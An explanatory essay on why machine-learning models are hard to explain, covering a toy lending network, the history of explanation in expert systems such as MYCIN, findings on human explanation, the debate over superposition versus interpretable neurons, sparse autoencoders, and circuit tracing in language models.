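# Why complex machine-learning models are hard to explain, and what research on human explanation offers explainable AI

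## What it takes to explain a model's decision to a person

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to give people reasons for what machine-learning models do. A model is a mathematical function that turns the description of a case into a prediction. In machine learning, a computer builds the model from patterns it finds in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such models to make decisions about people, who often want to know the reasons for a decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the wish for explanations to medical programs of the 1970s, and the name "explainable AI" to a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

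The wish for an explanation now has some legal force in Europe. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to heise online's news report *ECJ*, people must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision, and how.

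### A network small enough to read

Most models that are hard to explain are neural networks. A made-up network for a lender shows how they work. Its two input variables are an applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. Two neurons, A and B, sit between these inputs and the final score. A neuron is a computing unit that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. This output is called the neuron's activation.

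- A = max(0, income − 0.5 × missed payments)
- B = max(0, missed payments − 0.5 × income)
- score = 2 × A − B + 0.5

The lender refuses anyone whose score is below zero. For an applicant with an income of €2,000 and three missed payments, A is 0.5 and B is 2. The score is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the lender refuses the applicant.

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. This network has nine, counting the constants of A and B, which are both zero. A and B form one layer, and the unit that computes the score forms another. Large networks have many layers and billions of parameters.

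Researchers find the parameters by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers start from initial values, run the network on past cases whose outcome they know, and measure how far its outputs miss. Suppose the applicant above had repaid an earlier loan, and the right output for people who repay is 1. The network missed by 1.5, a squared error of 2.25. Changing the weight on B from −1 to −0.7 would raise the score to 0.1 and cut the squared error to 0.81. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates for every parameter at once which direction of change reduces the error, moves each parameter a small step that way, and repeats this over many examples. The researchers then test the network on cases they held back from training and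 put it to use if it predicts those well, without anyone having written down a reason for refusing an applicant.

### Explanation, interpretability and justification

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis gave a definition that suits this work: "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". In his example, a car crashes because the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Each of these had causes of its own, back to the driver's upbringing and beyond. If one person blames the tyre and another the drink, Lewis thought they disagree only about which part of the causal history matters for the inquiry at hand.

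The refusal likewise has several causes. The applicant would have scored 1.5 with two missed payments instead of three, or 0.25 with an income of €2,300. Either change would have led to approval, so the missed payments and the income are both causes. So are the nine parameters, the past borrowers whose records shaped them, and the lender's choice of zero as the cut-off. The arithmetic gives no basis for calling any one of these *the* cause.

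Lewis's definition also allows many kinds of information to count. An explainer can name a cause, trace a chain of causes, describe only the kind of process at work, or report that something played no part. "Just coincidence" explains why a CIA man was present at a sudden death, because it rules out a plot. Even a doctor who says that opium sends people to sleep through its "dormitive virtue" conveys a little, by ruling out that the opium is inert and somebody is slipping the patient another drug. "Insufficient credit standing" is about as informative. It tells the phone customer that the refusal had to do with her credit record and not with, say, a fault in the shop's computer, but it gives her nothing she could dispute.

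Explanation is distinct from interpretability and justification. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, follows Biran and Cotton in defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining the decision is one way to provide that understanding, and building a simpler model is another. A justification shows that a decision was good, but it need not describe how the decision was made. If the refused applicant went bankrupt a month later, the lender could justify the refusal without knowing anything about neurons A and B.

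Martens and colleagues describe a related confusion between "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is about the model, and "Why am I not creditworthy?", which is about the applicant's life. They say it troubles even data scientists with experience in studying causes. A model can predict default well from a quantity that merely correlates with the real cause, and a correct answer to the question about the model will then cite that quantity.

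### Three kinds of opacity

A model is opaque when a person cannot readily find out or understand why it produced an output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, each with its own remedy.

Some models are opaque because companies keep them secret, either to protect their business or to stop people from gaming them. Disclosing the model to the public, or in confidence to an auditor or regulator, removes this kind of opacity. Even small disclosures carry some risk for companies. Martens and colleagues note that telling applicants they would have got the loan with an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold.

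Some of the difficulty comes from a lack of technical training. Most people cannot read program code, so they cannot understand a model even when its code is public. They need either training or someone who can read the code and explain it to them.

Even when a model is open and the reader is an expert, machine learning at scale does not match the way people reason. Burrell illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe a digit by its bars, loops and diagonals, but the network does not divide the task up that way.

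Publishing the code does nothing to reduce this mismatch. The code for the lender's network amounts to the three formulas above with blanks in place of the numbers, and with other numbers the same code would approve the applicant. The lender would therefore have to publish the parameters as well. With nine parameters, a patient reader might notice that B is large when someone has missed many payments for their income. With billions, nobody can hold the relevant ones in mind, and none of them is labeled. Their positions are arbitrary too, because swapping A and B, along with their weights, leaves every applicant's score unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such equivalent orderings.

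Size alone can make a model hard to explain. A decision tree, a model made of nested if-then questions, is easy to read with five questions but practically impossible to read with a million, even though each question is still simple. One further difficulty with neural networks is superposition, in which a layer stores more features (properties the network represents internally) than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. As a result, a single neuron may have no single meaning.

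Watching a network train does not help much either. Stein and Raidl observe that even a network's designers, who have full access to the learning process, may not understand how it learns. They attribute this to properties that training shares with complex systems in nature, such as sensitivity to the starting values and to the data. Because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. This is less of a problem for someone explaining a single decision, because an explanation by Lewis's definition needs only some of the causal history, and the refused applicant did not ask for all of it.

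### From printed rules to the study of human explanation

Earlier AI programs were far easier to read. Expert systems, which researchers built from the 1970s on, used rules that human specialists supplied. The best known, MYCIN, gave advice on bacterial infections. One of its rules was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*.

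*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained itself. In one consultation it displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program printed the goal the answer would serve (determining the category of the organism), followed by three facts it had already established and the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again brought up the next goal in the chain. Typing HOW brought up the rule behind an established fact or, if the user had supplied the fact, the words "You said so". The program could do this because the people who wrote its rules had assembled them from a library of 60 components, each with a template for turning it into English.

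The printed rules were an accurate record of what the program had done, but they still disappointed people. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with them and being surprised by how little they helped. One rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program did not contain this reason. It also could not explain why it considered one hypothesis before another, which often depended only on the order in which people had typed in the rules. The builders had not thought of this as a defect. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this history, printing any readable trace of a program's reasoning was a substantial advance at the time.

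So MYCIN's users could inspect every rule and still not get the part of the causal history they wanted. Explaining a decision also required knowing what people want from an explanation, but when neural networks revived interest in the subject, few of the researchers working on it had looked into that.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that their colleagues were designing explanations for themselves. They called this "inmates running the asylum", after a book in which Alan Cooper blamed bad software on programmers who design for other programmers. They argued that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what would help someone who does not. As evidence, they went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on topic, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one derived its method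 from such research. Of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate, four used data from studies of human behaviour. The three researchers called the scan light and merely illustrative, and they acknowledged that some excellent work had scored badly on it.

Larger counts also suggest that few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, though the exact share is uncertain. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject and could confirm a test with people in 128, or 0.7%. Their search caught only papers whose title or abstract mentioned such a test in certain set phrases, so the true share is probably higher. Nauta and colleagues, whose survey they cite, looked at 300 papers from leading conferences and found tests with users in one in five. Martens and colleagues were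 still repeating the complaint about inmates in 2025.

Miller's own answer was to collect what other disciplines already knew. He surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, in a paper that reached its journal in 2019 and that gave the field much of its vocabulary, including "explainer" and "explainee" for the giver and the receiver of an explanation. He drew four findings from it:

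- Explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative (the foil) unspoken.
- They are selected, in that people pick one or two causes out of a great many and have predictable biases in which ones they pick.
- They are social, part of a conversation in which the explainer goes by what he or she thinks the explainee already believes.
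- Citing probabilities rarely improves them, because a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with it.

The evidence behind these findings comes mostly from people explaining everyday events to other people. Miller argues, rather than demonstrates, that the findings carry over to machines. His argument relies partly on de Graaf and Malle's claim that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. The findings also describe the explanations people ask for and accept, which are not always true. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which people disproportionately preferred simple explanations to more likely ones. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes serve better when the aim is to win trust, though a refused applicant would have good reason to object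 to that.

Someone explaining a refusal must therefore do four things in order. First, they find the causes by looking inside the model and sometimes into its training data. Second, they choose a few causes and word them for the person asking. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives a list of the hundred most important input variables, when $200 more in income would have been enough for approval. Third, they check that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the output. A letter that cites "employment stability" is unfaithful if the model never used that factor, even if it sounds sensible. Finally, they test the explanation on people to see whether it serves their purpose, which for the customer in Austria was to contest the decision.

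## Reading what single neurons do

The search for causes inside a model usually starts with the neuron, the smallest part that outputs its own number. In the lender's network, an analyst can name both neurons from their weights and could label B "payment trouble." In a network with many layers, this method stops working after the first layer, because later neurons take their inputs from other neurons that nobody has labeled yet. Analysts therefore name a neuron by watching when it fires and what it changes.

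Most of this work now concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it, and the final version determines the prediction. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a single neuron adds a fixed vector, a list of numbers that stays the same whatever the text, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The activation therefore determines only how much of that vector is added.

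To name a neuron, an analyst runs the model on a large collection of texts, records the neuron's activation at every token, and reads the passages where it fired most strongly. If those passages are all about Texas, the first guess is "text about Texas". Someone who has seen only this description can then try to predict which new passages will make the neuron fire. The analyst can also ablate the neuron (set its activation to zero) and see which of the model's predictions get worse. Language models now write many of the descriptions. In November, the blog of Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such data, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community (*The Residual Stream*, 2026).

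### Polysemantic neurons

The method worked well at first. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and found it easier to understand than expected. They could see it assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. If every neuron had been like this, an analyst could have explained that the network labeled a photo "car" because it detected wheels below windows.

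Other neurons in InceptionV1 were hard to label. One well-known neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and language models seemed to contain many of them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. For only 5,203 of those neurons, or 1.7%, did the explanation account for more than half of the variation in activation.

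When a polysemantic neuron fires, the analyst cannot tell which of its triggers caused it, and the input it gives to any later neuron is ambiguous in the same way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls these neurons a roadblock for the original project of working out what the network computes. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), forcing a single description onto such a neuron produces a vague generalisation that misses the specific patterns it fires on.

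### How superposition works

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the overlap of features within a layer. Researchers already suspected it in InceptionV1 but could not check, because nobody knew which features the network was storing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by defining the features themselves. They trained very small networks on artificial data in which each feature was usually zero. Each network had to compress the features into a layer with fewer neurons than features, then reconstruct them. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had neurons, and the researchers could see how.

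A network can fit three features into two neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the features are arrows of length 1 on that plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These neurons can output negative numbers. When a feature is active, the network adds its arrow to the activations. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products.

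| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readout for the three features | Readout with negatives cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read correctly once the network replaces negative numbers with zero, as max(0, …) does in the lender's network. When two features are active, they interfere with each other, and both read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every feature reads 0. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of cases, while exactly one is active in 13.5%. The network can therefore represent a third feature with little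 interference. If each were active half the time, two or more would coincide in half of all cases, and the interference would outweigh the benefit of the third feature. A property like "this text is about Texas" is absent from most texts, so language models have plenty of features rare enough to be represented this way.

The second column of the table also shows why an analyst would find these neurons confusing. The first neuron outputs −0.5 for two features that may be unrelated. The second neuron's output is high for one feature and low for another.

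Two neurons can represent few features without much interference, but a layer with thousands of neurons has a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, and each pair of them interferes only slightly. How many features fit depends on how the network reads them back. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey the theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If plain weighted sums must recover every possible combination of active features, the layer's width has to grow almost with the square of the number active at once. If a decoder instead searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the activations, the width only has to grow roughly in proportion to that number. In the fourth row of the table, such a search would find that 1, 1, 0 is the simplest answer without negative values, and so would remove the interference. But searching takes many steps,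 and the next layer of a network can only compute weighted sums and apply its cut-off.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes one such case, in which the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons store two features as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron fires for both features, yet the features do not overlap, and the network can recover both even when they are active together. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

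### Sparse autoencoders and what they lose

If the features are directions, an analyst can look for those directions instead of studying individual neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large learned list. The first of its two layers turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, with negative values set to zero, and the second approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Training reduces the sum of two penalties, one for reconstruction errors and one for the total strength of the active features.

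The second penalty makes the list sparse. In the three-feature example, the activations (1, 0) equal one unit of the first feature, but they also equal 1.5 units of the first plus half a unit of each of the others. Both versions rebuild the activations exactly, but the single-feature version has a total strength of 1 and the other 2.5, so training favours the single-feature version.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature fired for references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others fired for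 sarcasm or errors in code. *The Missing Curve Detectors* reports that autoencoders split some of the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 into parts with more uniform meanings.

The rewriting loses information, however. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest, only about 12 million of the 34 million features fired at all on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers considered their list of features incomplete and had no rigorous way to tell whether the features matched what the model computes. An autoencoder's first layer also has the weakness shown in the table. It computes weighted sums and sets negative results to zero, so it can misjudge the strengths of overlapping features that are active together.

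Bushnaq (2024) expressed the loss in terms of computing power, in a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that drew wide agreement from other researchers. When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq added that an autoencoder could miss half of the features, or nine-tenths of them, while the average quality of the predictions fell only a little.

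High feature scores are not fully reassuring either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An explanation built from autoencoder features may therefore be faithful to the autoencoder but not to the model, and the person who receives it cannot tell.

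### The return to neurons in 2026

Several groups returned to studying neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which roughly means that explaining what a model computes takes no more neurons than features. In October, the interpretability company Goodfire brought the argument to the public with a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it, Cammarata maintained that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, partly correcting his own earlier work as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

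The classic example of superposition was a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there, where nothing would interfere with it, so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". He considers the circuit ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published example. If he is right, the circuit doesn't meet the definition used by Shi and colleagues, who count features as superposed only if a decoder can recover each of them. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on his essay, Cammarata also found that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

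A retraining experiment supports him more strongly than either example. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. If lack of room forces networks to mix unrelated things, the neurons in the smallest versions should have been the most jumbled instead.

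Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

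The essay describes itself as an informal working hypothesis, and some prominent researchers were unimpressed. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not directly contradict each other, because an analyst could correctly label nearly every neuron and still be unable to say how the neurons together produce an answer.

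Goodfire followed in November with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Most of this model's neurons are in groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations among the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, by 2.9%.

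They also sorted each neuron's firings into modes, according to which neurons drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire, with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired, at least where the neuron fired strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

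Later that month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic judged a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, in larger or smaller amounts, so it could in principle push towards two unrelated things every time. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

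Their main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An analyst who looked only at what triggers the neuron would find software and scripture and call it polysemantic, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

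### What counts as one job

The John neuron shows that two camps can count the same neuron differently and both be right. Which count to use depends on the question. An analyst who sees this neuron fire knows that the model was moving towards the answer "John", but not whether a password program or a Gospel set it off. Suppose a neuron in a lender's model pushed towards refusal both for missed payments and for a certain postcode. It would have one function if judged by its output, but a refused applicant would want to know which trigger set it off, and would have a much better case against the lender if it was the postcode. The modes of Tigges and colleagues are more useful here than a single label because they group a neuron's firings by what caused them.

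Counting the poles separately also affects the score. If a neuron outputs positive numbers for one thing and negative numbers for something unrelated, Cammarata would count two clean poles. Shi and colleagues use almost the same arrangement, two features sharing one dimension, as their simplest case of superposition. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers one feature, and flipping the sign before doing so recovers the other, but the best plain weighted sum leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to count, though an analyst who knows about the poles can give a neuron two labels.

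Some neurons appear to have unrelated functions only because the analyst made an error. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to also respond to unrelated things. It was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, but the tool that judged it had looked only at the preceding text. In other cases, the analyst may lack the concept that connects the things a neuron responds to. A commenter on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* imagined someone who had never heard of entropy studying a gauge that measured it. The gauge would rise when a system got warmer and also when two gases mixed, so the observer would conclude that it was polysemantic.

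This defence of neurons can go too far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as information that one can recognise as the same across contexts, even if humans have no natural description for it. That definition is so broad that almost any two triggers might share something. Only someone who has watched the neuron develop would see "Iy" and "do it yourself" as one job. A concept that no human has would also be useless in a letter to an applicant, even if it was real inside the network.

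The best way to avoid stretching a label is to predict where the neuron will fire, because the analyst must commit to a description before seeing the results. Tigges and colleagues did this, but they used random text for comparison, which made the test easy. A judge who knows that a neuron fires for Colorado can easily rule out a recipe or a football report. Texts about Utah or skiing would show whether the description was precise.

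Shone and Dunlap tested neuron labels more rigorously by using the neurons for practical tasks. They chose neurons by the triggers and outputs their labels described, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations changed its behaviour about as well as adding vectors trained for that purpose. These results would be very unlikely if the labels were mostly wrong.

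### Weak activations and unusual texts

Neurons appear most specialized when they fire strongly. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single role depends on the threshold for counting such weak responses. About 97% of the strong activations in the small samples he examined closely were not arbitrary mixtures. The 1.7% for GPT-2 came from a stricter test, in which a short description had to account for most of the variation in a neuron's activation. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a more lenient test as well as better tools and newer models.

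Analysts can ignore weak activations only if the model does not use them. The main evidence that it mostly does not is the ablation by Tigges and colleagues, which *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines. The ablation kept 7.8% of the active neurons, but it covered a single model and left out the shared expert, which works on every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together and keeping the top 12% limits the rise in loss to 2.9%. That is still a small share, although larger models need more neurons per token.

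Inneratom-ai also suspects that the router accounts for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons will seem selective whatever they compute. In two other models with experts, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, instead of the router, grouped the tokens. Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Inneratom-ai has promised a separate test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

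Bushnaq's warning about averages also applies to the 2.9%. Removing something that matters in only one case out of ten thousand would barely change a model's average loss. Someone who must explain why one applicant was refused needs to know whether the weak activations mattered in that case, and can find out by removing them and running the case again.

The choice of texts raises a similar problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results were based on, and proposes some for which the results might not hold. These include gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, "glitch tokens" (odd strings that make models act strangely), and prompts with a newly invented pattern that the model must pick up as it reads. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons change with the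 dataset. For example, a neuron that fires for Texas in ordinary web pages may behave differently in gibberish.

As testingthewaters points out, researchers took up this kind of work largely to explain behaviour that nobody expected. People also tend to ask for reasons when an output surprises them. As a simple test, testingthewaters suggests that an explanation of a neuron should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. The published scores do not show whether the descriptions pass this test on unusual inputs, so a description deserves less trust the more an input differs from the texts it was based on.

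### What remains of superposition

The toy models still show that networks can store more features than they have neurons, and that they learn to do so when the features are rare. Whether large models do this, and where, remains an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still gives superposition as a reason why neurons respond to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

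In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons ("MLP" refers to the blocks that contain them). If neurons used superposition as well, she argues, the interference would add up to too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more resources than superposition saved. A theoretical result from Shi and colleagues gives her some support. For certain families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in a family needs more width than a layer that merely stores the answers. Since neurons compute, while the residual stream largely stores information and passes it on, it would make sense for the stream to be more compressed. On this view, Templeton and colleagues were right to apply their autoencoders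 to the residual stream.

Even there, the assumption that features are directions is in doubt. In the three-feature example, doubling an arrow means twice as much of the same feature, and adding two arrows means both features are present. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested both rules on ordinary language models using steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained one vector that made a model perform four different tasks depending only on how much of it he added. He also trained two vectors that each produced one task and whose sum produced an unrelated third.

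Hewitt's experiments show that the rules can fail, but not how often they fail in normal use. One could object that he built these vectors to break the rules and that a model may never use such directions by itself. He replies that he sees no reason to consider the directions from autoencoders any more natural, though he allows that some directions may follow the rules.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model could then store a fact as a combination of neurons that each have a readable meaning. Because there are far more possible combinations than neurons, this could explain how a model stores more facts than it has neurons, which once seemed to require superposition. To explain an answer, an analyst must then find out which neurons were involved and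 how they interacted.

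## Following a computation through many parts

In the lender's network, an analyst who has named both neurons can also account for the whole refusal. For the applicant with an income of €2,000 and three missed payments, the connections contribute:

| Receiving unit | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | income +2, missed payments −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | missed payments +3, income −1 | 2 |
| Score | A +1, B −2, constant +0.5 | −0.5 |

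The entire computation has six connections and a constant, and a person can see at a glance that B outweighed A. A large language model also works by adding up contributions, but a single word can depend on millions of them, and naming every neuron doesn't reduce their number. Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding the contributions that mattered most to one output. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that such a method picks out.

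### Building a readable copy

In March 2025, Anthropic published a detailed version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers considered neurons too polysemantic to trace directly, so they trained a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts what the neurons there will add, using a few active features. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and all later ones, which makes the circuits much simpler.

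Substituting these features for the neurons produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

A copy that is wrong half the time can't be trusted to explain a particular output, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They measure the difference between the copy and the original at every layer and add it back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also give the copy the original's attention patterns. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, and its pattern determines how much information each token receives from each earlier one.

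After these corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two reach the output by the same steps. Testing that requires changing something inside the original.

### From millions of connections to a diagram

With attention held fixed, the contributions between features add up as they do in the lender's table. The program multiplies each feature's activation by the strength of its connection to each later feature. This produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose connections show how much one node contributed to another. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

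A pruning program then removes the nodes and connections with little direct or indirect influence on the output. With the usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, far too many to take in. Researchers therefore label the features and group related ones by hand, and the diagrams they publish show only these groups.

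### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, with a transcoder of 30 million features. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

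The graph contained evidence of both a two-step path and a shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that pushes the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features activated features that promote the word "Austin". The shortcut went from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

The researchers then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

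In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced that answer. The test shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much of the original "Austin" came from the shortcut.

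Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. The procedure holds the earlier layers at their altered values, so some of the effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which is a good safeguard.

### What the graphs leave out

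Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

A step can be missing from a graph even if the model performed it. In about half of the poems they studied, the researchers found features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", active before the model had started the line that would end with it. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

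Error nodes are another gap. A graph shows what an error node contributed but has no connections leading into the node, so a reader can't trace the computation back past it.

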